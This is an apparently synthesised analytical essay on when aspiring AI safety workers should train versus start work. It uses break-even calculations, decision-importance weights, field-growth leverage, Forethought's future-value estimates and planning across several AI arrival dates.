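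The example supports a high value of a for people who have good connections and can start at once, but it is weaker evidence about students. People who reacted quickly in 2020 are easy to remember, while equally able people who weren't in a position to help went unnoticed, so nobody knows how often being ready was enough. A crisis is also a bad time to apply for a job. Someone whose usefulness depends on a government post, a security clearance or access to a company's systems would have an a close to 0 until they had it, however much they had learned.

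People can raise a while they train. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who takes a detour from the work they care about to stay involved in small ways, for example by attending conferences or volunteering. It gives this advice because people otherwise drift away from their original aims, but keeping up these contacts would also make it easier to step in after arrival. In the example with a 20% risk, raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the break-even gain from 25% to 10%.

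### Weighting years by what they decide

A more general approach lies between counting a career evenly until arrival and counting it only at arrival. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin recommends asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. A period's decision importance is its share of everything that will be settled about AI's effect on the future, so the shares add up to 100% over all time. tlevin recalls that William MacAskill once suggested planning around "the crucial year", but thinks the important decisions could take much more or much less than a year.

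People have probably already made some of the decisions. Others will come shortly before or after AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and if people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation. Weighting each period by the importance of its decisions therefore replaces both the survival chance and the post-arrival share, and removes the need to pick a date after which work loses its value.

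tlevin applies this to the master's degree with a 40% gain, which tied with starting work immediately when the forecast was a single date. The student is on the course in 2027 and 2028, and the degree stops making a difference after 2036, by which time the rest of the person's résumé matters more.

tlevin assigns 15% of decision importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, endorsed these rough numbers in conversation.

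| Period | Decision importance | Impact on the immediate path | Impact with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 15 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 20 | 28 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | 103 |

The path with the degree scores 103, against 100 without it. The student gives up 15 points of decision importance, and the gain from the degree applies to 45 points, so the break-even gain is 15/45, or 33%. The 40% of decision importance that falls after 2036 is the same on both paths, so it does not affect the comparison.

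tlevin explains the result by saying that the years after the degree are more important than 2027 and 2028. That is true of the periods as a whole, but the later ones are longer. If the 15% is spread evenly from June 2026, when tlevin published the example, to the end of 2028, each year before 2029 has about 6% of the decision importance. Each year has a little over 6% in 2029–2032 and 5% in 2033–2036. The weights are nearly flat for a decade, and a flat weight is already enough for the degree to win, because the student then gives up two years and benefits for eight.

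Spreading the 15% this way also puts some of it before the course begins, so the student would give up only about 12 points and the break-even gain would be 26%. If the degree kept raising the person's impact by the same percentage after 2036, the gain would apply to 85 points instead of 45, and the break-even gain would be only 18% even if the student lost all 15 points.

Greenblatt's forecast of AI's abilities gives a very different answer. As tlevin summarises it, there is a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. If the student assumed that work counts for nothing after that milestone and that the risk stays constant after 2031, the break-even gain would be about 51%, and the degree would not be worth taking. Decision importance gives a break-even gain of 33%, which this forecast would match with a post-arrival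 share of nearly a half. Greenblatt's numbers therefore imply that people will still be deciding a great deal after AI has taken over AI research.

The difference is larger for slower investments. A ten-year project that starts in 2027 and pays off only after 2036 would have access to 40% of the decision importance, so it would need to be about 2.5 times as good as work that starts immediately and continues at the same level. If the deadline is the automation of AI research, it would need to be about five times as good.

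The master's degree comes out ahead by only a narrow margin, however. If three points of decision importance moved from after 2036 to before 2029, the break-even gain would be 18/45, or 40%, and the degree would only break even. Since tlevin wrote in June 2026, several forecasters have moved their dates earlier by more than this change would require. Someone who shared Jurkovic's view might put half of decision importance before 2029. If the rest were split in the same proportions as before, the degree would have to raise yearly impact by 189%. Even on the original numbers, the degree comes out behind once tlevin also adjusts for leverage, which gives more weight to the years before 2029.

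## Whether a year of work is worth more now than later

tlevin's last adjustment to the master's degree example concerns leverage. Most of the calculations so far gave a unit of work the same effect whether AI arrives in three years or in thirty. People who think it does more good when arrival is early usually point to the growth of the field, to research that has to happen in sequence, and to the difficulty of planning for a distant situation.

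### How a growing field dilutes each worker

Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when a problem's difficulty is uncertain across several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years then helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year has a value proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

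The total work done before AI arrives, x, is larger if AI arrives later. Suppose the field has long grown by 20% a year and continues to do so. The total then also grows by 20% a year, so each year of delay in AI's arrival makes an extra researcher-year worth a sixth less. It is worth less than a quarter as much if AI arrives in ten years as it is if AI arrives in two. The date of the work makes no difference here. If AI arrives in 2032, a year of research in 2027 and one in 2031 each add one unit to the same total.

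In a March 2023 comment on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Benjamin Todd objected that Alex Lawsen's calculation treated all work before transformative AI arrives as equally valuable. Todd estimated that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the danger came. Doing a year of community building one year earlier would therefore make it 10–20% more valuable. He concluded that a year of labour now is worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years.

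His multiple of 3 to 10 is a little higher than his growth rates imply. Growth of 10% to 20% a year compounds to between 2.6 and 6.2 times over ten years, while multiples of 3 and 10 need growth of 12% and 26%. The higher end is still possible, because the field would start the decade growing much faster than 20%. If growth slowed evenly from 40% to 15%, the field would become about 11 times as large. Someone who recruits one person today would then have added about 11 people by the end of the decade, if that recruit brings in others as fast as the field grows.

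Todd's estimate of 40% has been fairly accurate for staff numbers. A 2025 count of organisations found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022, or 40% growth a year. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, and people in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. The count leaves out many academics and others who work outside AI safety organisations.

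Funding has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. Job advertisements are a weaker guide to growth. LinkedIn's chief executive said that advertisements related to AI safety had risen 91% in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), but the category includes child-safety analysts and compliance staff.

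More funding doesn't reduce the value of each worker the way more staff does. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff time is what mainly limits its grantmaking. If funding triples while the number of workers rises by 40%, funding per worker roughly doubles, and the next person to join may be worth more than the last.

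Lawsen answered Todd the next day. He agreed that neglectedness (how few people are working on a problem) belonged in a fuller model, but said he had also left out factors that favor working later. One is that research leads may become more effective as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior people who need direction. Another is that people who work just before artificial general intelligence arrives will have a much better idea of what it looks like. Todd accepted that work could become more valuable closer to arrival and said he should have mentioned it.

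Lawsen's point about research leads looks stronger in 2026. Fellowships expect to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates this year, about twice the number of people who worked in the field in 2025, and employers are short of senior researchers who can supervise them. This influx will fully dilute the value of a course that produces one more junior researcher, but it may not dilute the value of training someone to supervise well, because good supervisors make the newcomers more productive.

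### Research that has to happen in sequence

Todd also argued that 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called this serial depth and compared it to a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Coefficient Giving says organisations also need calendar time to hire, expand and make plans, so resources they receive today are worth more than resources they receive in two years.

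Whether someone doing sequential work should start at once depends on whether training would speed up the sequence. Suppose a project consists of steps that would take one person five years, and nobody else will do them. If she starts now, she finishes in five years. If she trains for a year and then works 30% faster, she finishes sooner, after 1 + 5/1.3 years, or about 4.8.

The break-even gain is 25%, the same as for a fixed five-year horizon, because the length of the project replaces the years until AI arrives. Training at the start is therefore more worthwhile in a long project, provided AI is unlikely to arrive before the project ends.

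The answer changes if some steps take a fixed amount of time. A government consultation might take a year whoever drafts the proposal, and trust between negotiators may take several years to build. If two of the five years are waiting time, a year of training speeds up only the other three, and the break-even gain doubles to 50%. If all five are waiting time, training can't make up for the delay it causes.

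Ord was less sure about serial depth than about any other factor in the essay. The business examples he knew suggested that work has to start at most a couple of years ahead. He also thought that starting early risks spending time on the wrong problem.

### Seeing the problem more clearly later

Ord called the risk that early work turns out to be misdirected nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may then discover that a different part of the problem was more important, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. If they had waited, they could have chosen better, so other things being equal, a unit of work is worth more the later it comes.

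Ord listed several kinds of work that are nevertheless better done early. Course-setting means finding out that a community is heading the wrong way and changing direction, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Education is a form of self-improvement, and someone who gets a degree early has more years to use it. Growth means using labour now to create more labour later. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred extra hours of work, though only until the people most interested had all joined. Political influence, money and general skills are also less affected by nearsightedness, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter.

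So the classic argument for later work also supported early training. Ord suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades, from movement building and course-setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading researchers, the median was 2050. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. If that value grew tenfold at a constant rate over 30 years, it would rise by about 8% a year. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, so at the same rate, specific research done in 2026 would be worth about 40% as much as research done just before transformative AI arrives.

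Cotton-Barratt drew a different conclusion from nearsightedness. People today can see what would help if AI comes soon more clearly than what would help if it comes in 50 years, so they should be more willing to work on the early case. Only they can work on it, while many others will be able to prepare for a late arrival and may have more money and better tools by then.

He built two models to compare work on AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work on AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). In the first, work done today has no effect on how much work others do. In the second, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the total done so far keeps it 1% higher from then on. A few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford supplied the estimates.

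| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work done by arrival if AI comes later, relative to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far on the later problem, relative to the soon problem | 3 | 1–10 |

The first model multiplies the first three medians to get 3.3, so extra work on the soon problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the later problem. The second multiplies the first and last medians to get 0.66, which makes extra work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay in between.

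Without the probabilities, leverage alone is 15 times as high for early arrival in the first model and three times as high in the second. But the estimates behind these numbers vary widely. In the first model, early work is about an eighth as valuable as later work if every ratio takes its lowest value, and about 150 times as valuable if every ratio takes its highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

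### A fall in leverage acts like a higher chance of arrival

Leverage is easy to add to the earlier formulas if it falls at a steady rate. Suppose it is lower by a fraction d for each year later that arrival comes, and the yearly chance of arrival is a constant h.

1. The probability that AI arrives in year t is h × (1 − h)^(t − 1).
2. Leverage in that case is (1 − d)^(t − 1), relative to arrival in the first year.
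3. Work done in year n helps only if AI arrives in year n or later. Its weight is the sum, over those years, of the probability multiplied by the leverage.
4. Each year's weight is therefore (1 − h) × (1 − d) times the weight of the year before.

If the yearly chance of arrival is h and leverage falls by a fraction d each year, the weight falls by h + d − h × d every year. With a 5% yearly chance of arrival and a 10% yearly fall in leverage, the person should plan as if leverage were constant and the chance were 14.5%. The same is true if the value of work depends on when the work is done, as in Todd's argument about community building.

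If returns are logarithmic and the field grows by a fraction G each year, 1 − d equals 1/(1 + G). The break-even gain for one year of full-time training before a long career is then (1 + G)/(1 − h) − 1.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Field doesn't grow | Grows 10% a year | Grows 20% a year | Grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 16% | 26% | 47% |
| 20% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 133% |

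Leverage matters even to someone who thinks transformative AI is far away. At a 5% chance of arrival, a year of training needs only a small gain to break even, but if the field grows 20% a year, the gain needed is five times as large. The rule for when to stop training changes too, and training is worth continuing only as long as skill grows faster than the sum of the risk of arrival and the rate at which leverage falls. On the learning curve used earlier, the best length of training at a 5% risk was 4.3 years. If leverage also falls by 15% a year, the best length is 2.1 years, the same as at a 20% risk with constant leverage.

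The table overstates the effect if growth slows, which Ord expects in any movement. Suppose leverage falls by a sixth each year for five years, as it would in a field growing by 20% a year, and then stays level. At a 5% chance of arrival, the break-even gain is then about 12% instead of 26%.

Nearsightedness, by contrast, favors later work. If specific research becomes 8% more valuable each year and the annual chance of transformative AI arriving is only 5%, waiting is better even for people who learn nothing in the meantime. Field growth and nearsightedness probably both apply. If the field grows by 20% a year, research becomes 8% more relevant each year, and the annual chance of arrival is 5%, a year of training must raise a person's productivity by about 17% to break even.

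### What leverage does to the master's degree

tlevin applied leverage to periods instead of using a steady rate. The reasons, which tlevin credits to Ryan Greenblatt, are neglectedness and tractability. If there is more time, many more people, including world leaders, will probably start to work on the problem, and projects that already exist will have time to pay off. If AI comes soon, people probably know which countries and companies will build it, roughly what techniques they will use, and who will be in power.

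tlevin gave decisions before 2029 a multiplier of 3, those from 2029 to 2036 a multiplier of 1, and later ones a multiplier of 1/3. The table applies these to the decision importance of each period and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share of the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
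| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The immediate path again scores 100, while the path with the degree falls from 103 to 74. tlevin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive at once with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

The break-even gain rises from 15/45, or 33%, to 45/45, or 100%, so the degree would have to double the person's yearly impact. Only the first multiplier causes this rise. The 1/3 multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect, because in this example the degree makes no difference by then.

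Even a much smaller multiplier, anything above 1.2, would make the degree a mistake. A 40% gain on 45 points is worth 18 points, and the student gives up 15 points multiplied by the early period's leverage.

The margin is wider on the two more generous assumptions considered earlier, that some of the early decisions come before the course begins and that the degree keeps its 40% advantage after 2036. With both assumptions and tlevin's multipliers, the break-even gain is about 60%, which is still too high. The early multiplier would have to fall to about 2 for the degree to break even. Part-time work would also help, since on the original assumptions a student who kept 60% of their normal output during the course would need a gain of only 40%.

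tlevin says the multipliers may be totally wrong. They adapt the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. tlevin thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as those for lower ones.

The field's growth provides a rough check on tlevin's multipliers. If AI arrived in 2033 instead of 2028, five more years of growth at 25% would make the total work done about three times as large and leverage about a third as high. Twelve more years at 20% would cut leverage to about a ninth, which matches the ratio of tlevin's last multiplier to the first. So the multipliers are what dilution alone would produce in a field growing 20–25% a year, which is slower than the staff count grew from 2022 to 2025. The check assumes logarithmic returns, and Cotton-Barratt said the results of his own models depended heavily on that assumption.

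### Whether early arrival really has more leverage

Neglectedness and tractability affect how much a person can reduce the risk, but the benefit of reducing it also depends on how good the future would be if people succeeded. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds this factor, comparing futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

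The note separates two ways to help. One is to make it less likely that AI systems take control from humanity, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. The other is to improve the future if there is no takeover, for instance by making it harder to use AI to seize power in a coup. That is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

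For the first kind of work, two Forethought researchers each estimated the chance that a future without a takeover would turn out nearly as good as possible. They multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group ends up controlling almost everything, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people don't go wrong in working out or agreeing on what to do.

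| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | 2035 relative to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Second researcher | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 |

The two researchers' absolute estimates differ by a factor of about four or five for the two earlier dates, but only the ratios matter for choosing between dates, and their ratios are much closer. Both put the highest value on 2035. An early arrival leaves less time to prevent extreme concentration of power. The first researcher put the risk of a coup in the United States, if it dominates, at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. A late arrival makes it more likely that China leads, in which case both researchers expect power to be more concentrated.

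Someone working against takeover should therefore prefer the 2027 case only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 case on the first researcher's numbers, or 54% more on the second's. If tlevin's multiplier of 3 covers only the reduction in risk, dividing it by these ratios gives 2.3 or 1.9. The master's degree would then need a gain of 78% or 65%, so it still comes out behind. For the degree to come out ahead, the original multiplier would have to be below about 1.5 on the first researcher's numbers and below about 1.85 on the second's.

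For experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, Forethought thinks the advantage of arriving early is plausibly large enough to favor starting now, since people will be scarcer than money if there is little time. A new graduate may not be in that group. A junior employee who needs months of supervision takes up the time of the senior people who are hardest to find, which lowers the output from starting now even before leverage is considered.

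Funders, by contrast, can invest their money while they wait, and organisations can absorb more of it if they have time to grow. If progress is slow, there could also be a long period in which money can buy research from AI systems that work as well as human researchers and remain under control. Forethought therefore recommends that funders focus on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives around 2035. A person who takes a well-paid job to donate later is in a similar position, and has less reason than a researcher to give extra weight to the next few years.

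Forethought's advice is about which arrival date to prepare for, so it is compatible with Coefficient Giving's view that money spent today is worth more than money spent in two years. For example, a grant made now to build an organisation that can use far more money in 2030 follows both.

Leverage may even rise with time for people who want to improve the future after a takeover is avoided. Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AI arrives later, because more people will have worked on preventing it and progress will probably be slower once it starts. It can't tell whether improving that future gets easier or harder over time, so it tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on AI arriving at dates such as 2045. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI arrives before 2029 and 75% if it arrives between 2029 and 2036. If nothing else differs, the early multiplier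 is 0.8 instead of 3, so the degree breaks even at a 27% gain and is worth taking at 40%.

Forethought's case for late arrival is partly that people and organisations have time to build up resources. If someone weighing up a course counted their own growing skills here, they would be counting them twice, because the training gain already includes them. The multiplier should cover only changes in how much the same work achieves.

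The two researchers are not very confident in these estimates. At first they expected the future to be most valuable if AI came late, and they write that a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have ranked the early date first. They put more weight on the need to include the value of the future than on the numbers.

### Work that stays useful if the date is wrong

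The effect of leverage also depends on how well work aimed at one date carries over to another. In his 2026 essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord argued that approaches designed around today's companies and politicians will lose value if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later. Large language models did not exist in 2017, which is as far from 2026 as 2035 is.

One reply to the essay agreed that everyone should use a broad forecast but still recommended that most people focus on early arrival. In its author's experience, work aimed at early arrival is usually still useful and rarely harmful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. The author took most seriously the counterargument that much of the work should go into improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, where leverage may be higher if AI comes late. The author disagreed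 but was very uncertain.

Another reply gave an example of work that doesn't transfer. Its author had found almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI comes soon. Much of the research on those problems assumes there will be time to publish, persuade and legislate. The best answer the author could find for the early case was to pause AI development, which would call for campaigning instead of further research.

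Differences in transfer can matter as much as differences in leverage. Suppose work does its full good if it was aimed at the right date and half as much if it was aimed at the wrong one. With equal leverage, aiming at early arrival does more expected good if early arrival has more than a 50% chance. If early arrival has three times the leverage, the threshold is 25%. Now suppose work aimed at early arrival keeps 70% of its value if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival keeps only 30% if AI comes early. The thresholds fall to 30% with equal leverage and 12.5% with triple leverage.

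No one has measured how well such work transfers, and the two replies rest on impressions. Forethought agrees in part, noting that research aimed at early arrival builds a community that could move on to other problems. But it adds that some preparations for a late arrival must start before people know that AI is late. Political candidates need years in junior offices before they can win senior ones, and building an AI safety community in China would also take a long time.

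tlevin describes a master's degree as a relatively flexible investment, because a graduate can respond to whatever the situation is in 2029, whereas a researcher who prepares for a distant arrival has to guess what AI will look like by then. A degree is much less flexible if AI arrives before the student graduates. Lawsen told Todd that it is also easier to change plans in one direction than the other. Someone who learns that AI is further away than they thought can still go and train, but someone who only learns that AI is close when it arrives has no time to switch.

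## Plans for several arrival dates, and when to change them

People can prepare for a change of forecast by deciding beforehand what they would do at each of several dates. In 2023 Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS research fellowship, published an exercise of this kind in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, where "argmax" means the option with the highest score. Kidd had seen many newcomers adopt short timelines and drop everything for research that might pay off in time, although many of them had too little experience to contribute much so soon. He sometimes asks such people to do four things:

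1. Write down the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

Kidd wrote the post in half an hour and offered it as a rough model. He thought the three dates were a good default spread given opinion in the field at the time, and told a commenter who expected AGI within five years that they could choose others. Anyone who does the exercise at the end of 2026 has to move the dates, because a plan for 2027 would have almost no time to work.

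### Scoring each plan at every date

Taken literally, the exercise scores each plan only at the date it was made for. But a plan for 2032 may also do some good if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2042. Suppose a person gives the three dates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% and estimates what each plan would achieve in every case:

| Plan made for | Impact if AGI arrives in 2027 | In 2032 | In 2042 | Score under Kidd's rule | Expected impact |
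|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2032 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 2042 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Under Kidd's rule, the person picks the 2027 plan, which has the lowest expected impact of the three. The 2032 plan's expected impact is 60% higher, mainly because it does almost as much good as the 2042 plan if transformative AI arrives in 2042. The 2027 plan would need an impact of 16, instead of 10, if AI arrives in 2027 to match the 2032 plan.

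The result of Kidd's rule also depends on how finely the person divides the future. If they split the 2027 case into 2026 and 2028, with a 20% probability each, the best early plan scores only 2, and the 2042 plan scores highest, at 3.6. Yet the person's beliefs have hardly changed, and the expected impact of each plan is about the same as before.

Filling in the whole table takes nine estimates instead of three, but it avoids both problems. Kidd comes close to this when he suggests blending elements of the three plans, which is why he put a "~" for "roughly" in front of "argmax". He recommends blending to people who are risk averse about their own impact and want to achieve something whenever AGI arrives. But the 2032 plan has the highest plain average, so someone who is risk neutral should choose it too.

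### A sprint against a slow investment

In 2026 a first-year university student published a version with two scenarios and an estimate for every case. One path is to get into technical AI safety research as fast as possible. The other is to invest slowly by staying at university, building foundations and perhaps recruiting others.

| Path | Impact on a short timeline | Impact on a medium timeline | Expected impact if both are equally likely |
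|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The sprint gains 5 units if the timeline is short and loses 48 if it is medium, so it is the better plan only if the odds of a short timeline are better than 48 to 5, or about 91%. The student thought that needing this much confidence should worry anyone making such an uncertain forecast, and concluded that people should bet on the scenario where they can do the most good, even if it isn't the most likely one.

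The numbers are invented, as the student says, and the conclusion depends mostly on the 50. With that figure, the slow investor achieves 25 times as much as the sprinter after a few years. That is far more than the two- to fivefold growth 80,000 Hours expects within a career path, and more than the tenfold gain Todd has claimed for investing in career capital, organisations or movements.

The 2 is also doubtful. The student assumes that the sprinter uses up their savings and never builds deep foundations, but on a medium timeline the sprinter has several more years to learn from the job and could go back to university. If G is the slow investor's lead on a medium timeline, sprinting is the better choice only when the student's confidence in a short timeline is above G/(G + 5).

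| Slow investor's impact on a medium timeline | Sprinter's impact on a medium timeline | Confidence in a short timeline at which the sprint wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 91% |
| 50 | 25 | 83% |
| 20 | 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 62% |
| 10 | 6 | 44% |

The last two figures are within the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for the probability that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A student who accepts that forecast and expects a fivefold lead from investing therefore faces a close decision.

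Some people may also set the value of a sprint on a short timeline too low at 5 units. One commenter on Kidd's post thought aspiring researchers drastically underestimate what they could do if AGI came soon, especially outside research, in governance or public outreach. Another noted that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. If the 5 is raised to 15 and the student's other numbers stay the same, the confidence needed falls from 91% to 76%.

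### Leaving early and starting late

In both tables, the choice is final. A commenter on Kidd's post proposed comparing policies instead, such as following one plan until 2027 and switching to another if AGI has not arrived by then. Being able to change course later has its own value, which economists call option value. Switching out of a PhD is easier than switching into one.

Suppose a student thinks the risk of arrival is either 50% a year (the fast case) or 5% a year (the slow case), as continuous rates. She considers the two equally likely and will learn which is true after one year. One year of training raises her output by 20%, and two years raise it by 40%, but she produces nothing while she trains. Work after arrival counts for nothing, and she never retires.

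1. Working now at an output of 1 is worth 1/h, the expected wait for arrival. That is 2 in the fast case and 20 in the slow case, or 11 on average.
2. Training for T years to reach an output of K is worth K × e^(−hT)/h, because e^(−hT) is the chance that AI has not arrived when the training ends.
3. Two years of training are therefore worth 1.4 × e^(−1)/0.5, or 1.0, in the fast case and 1.4 × e^(−0.1)/0.05, or 25.3, in the slow case. The average is 13.2.
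4. If she leaves after one year in the fast case, she gets 1.2 × e^(−0.5)/0.5, or 1.5, there. The slow case is unchanged, and the average is 13.4.

The right to leave adds only 0.2, because there is so little time to work in the fast case that improving it hardly matters. The last column of the next table gives the results if work has ten times as much leverage in the fast case as in the slow one. The last row adds a plan in which she works for a year first and starts the two-year course only if the case is slow.

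| Plan | Fast case | Slow case | Average | Average if work in the fast case counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work now and never train | 2.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| Train for two years whatever happens | 1.0 | 25.3 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| Train, but leave after a year in the fast case | 1.5 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 19.95 |
| Work for a year, then train in the slow case | 2.0 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 22.5 |

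With tenfold leverage, committing to the full course is worth 2.2 units less than working now, but the option to leave recovers almost all of that loss. It recovers less if the course pays off mainly at the end, as college does in its last year. If the student gains nothing from completing only one year, training with the option to leave is worth 18.7 units, so she recovers less than half of the loss.

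Working first is the best plan in both columns, but only if she can still get a place on the course a year later. If she can't, she gets only the 11 or 20 units from working now. When work counts equally in both cases, working first beats taking the place and keeping the right to leave only if she has at least about a 94% chance of a later place. A student whose offer won't come again therefore has a good reason to accept it, while one who can defer for a year should usually do so and take a job in the meantime. With tenfold leverage, working first is at least as good even if the offer lapses.

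The calculation optimistically assumes that reliable news comes after exactly one year. If the news is only suggestive, the student should leave when she is at least 79% sure that the case is fast, or at least 27% sure if work in the fast case counts ten times as much. Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us. But the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 did so on evidence that came before arrival, so a student can expect some useful warning, if not certainty.

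The arrival of AI comes too late to be a useful warning. In the fast case, there is a 39% chance that AI arrives during the student's first year, before she learns anything. If only its arrival could tell the two cases apart, she would never get a new reason to leave, because a year without it raises the probability of the slow case from 50% to 61%. Lawsen described this kind of late warning to Todd under *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, and thought it favours acting as if timelines are short.

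A person's plan partly determines how much new evidence they get. A commenter on Kidd's post noted that someone who plans for each date as if it were certain will see no value in a plan that provides evidence about dates, or about how much they could achieve in each case. A job alongside people who build or test advanced AI may be worth more than its direct impact because it provides such evidence.

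Another commenter on the post used a rule of thumb for how long to explore before settling on a path, which is to spend the first 37% or so of the available time only looking. The rule comes from a mathematical puzzle about picking the best of a series of candidates. With AGI expected in 15 years, it gives five or six years of exploration. But the commenter had already spent eight months studying alignment and a few years as a software engineer. Counting all of that as exploration left about three years, and counting a computer science degree too left less than one. The puzzle assumes a known deadline and a prize only for the very best choice, neither of which applies to a career.

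### Different people, different dates

Kidd asked his readers what would happen if everyone followed his rule. People with similar forecasts and skills would all prepare for the same arrival date, and nobody would prepare for the others. One commenter worried that if everyone did a PhD, the field would produce less research in the meantime and have less to show other scientists.

In his March 2023 reply to Lawsen, Todd suggested that if someone thinks timelines are equally likely to be under ten years, medium or longer, it might be best for 70% of people to focus on the first case and 15% on each of the others. His reason was that a person can achieve more if AI comes soon. Some people would still build long-term career capital, but fewer than normal.

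Todd did not say how he arrived at the split, but a simple model can produce it. Suppose the benefit of preparing for each case rises with the logarithm of the work people put into it. The best split is then proportional to each case's probability times its importance. If each case has a probability of one third, the split should be 70/15/15 when the short case is about 4.7 times as important as each of the others, and 60/20/20 when it is three times as important. With the same factor of 4.7 and probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the split is 54/17/29, so a community that thinks AI will probably take a long time could still reasonably put half of its people on the short case.

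This argument depends on diminishing returns, because without them everyone should work on whichever case has the highest product of probability and importance. Diminishing returns matter much less to one person, whose work adds very little to the total, so an individual can prepare for a single date as long as others cover the rest.

Ord recommends that kind of specialisation in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He argues that governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible date, but individuals don't have to hedge against all of them. Ord compares this to a town near a volcano that may erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

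People may spread their efforts more than they should because they fear regret. Ord imagines finishing a book manuscript after three and a half years and seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but he doesn't think the prospect of feeling like a "chump" is a sound basis for a decision. The book could still have been the best choice given what he knew when he started.

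Which date an extra person should prepare for depends on how many people are already preparing for each one, and nobody has a good count. Ord suspects, though he isn't sure, that people who work on AI safety are betting on early arrival rather than hedging. He thinks governments make the opposite mistake, which he considers more serious. Wiblin knew of no organisation dedicated to working out what society should do when there is no work left for humans, and building one might take three years. As an example of work that suits a later date, Ord cites Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who is looking for ways to build AI with stronger safety guarantees than current methods offer. The project might come too late if AI takes over AI research next year, but in the 2030s it could give governments a reason to delay superintelligence and wait for a safer alternative.

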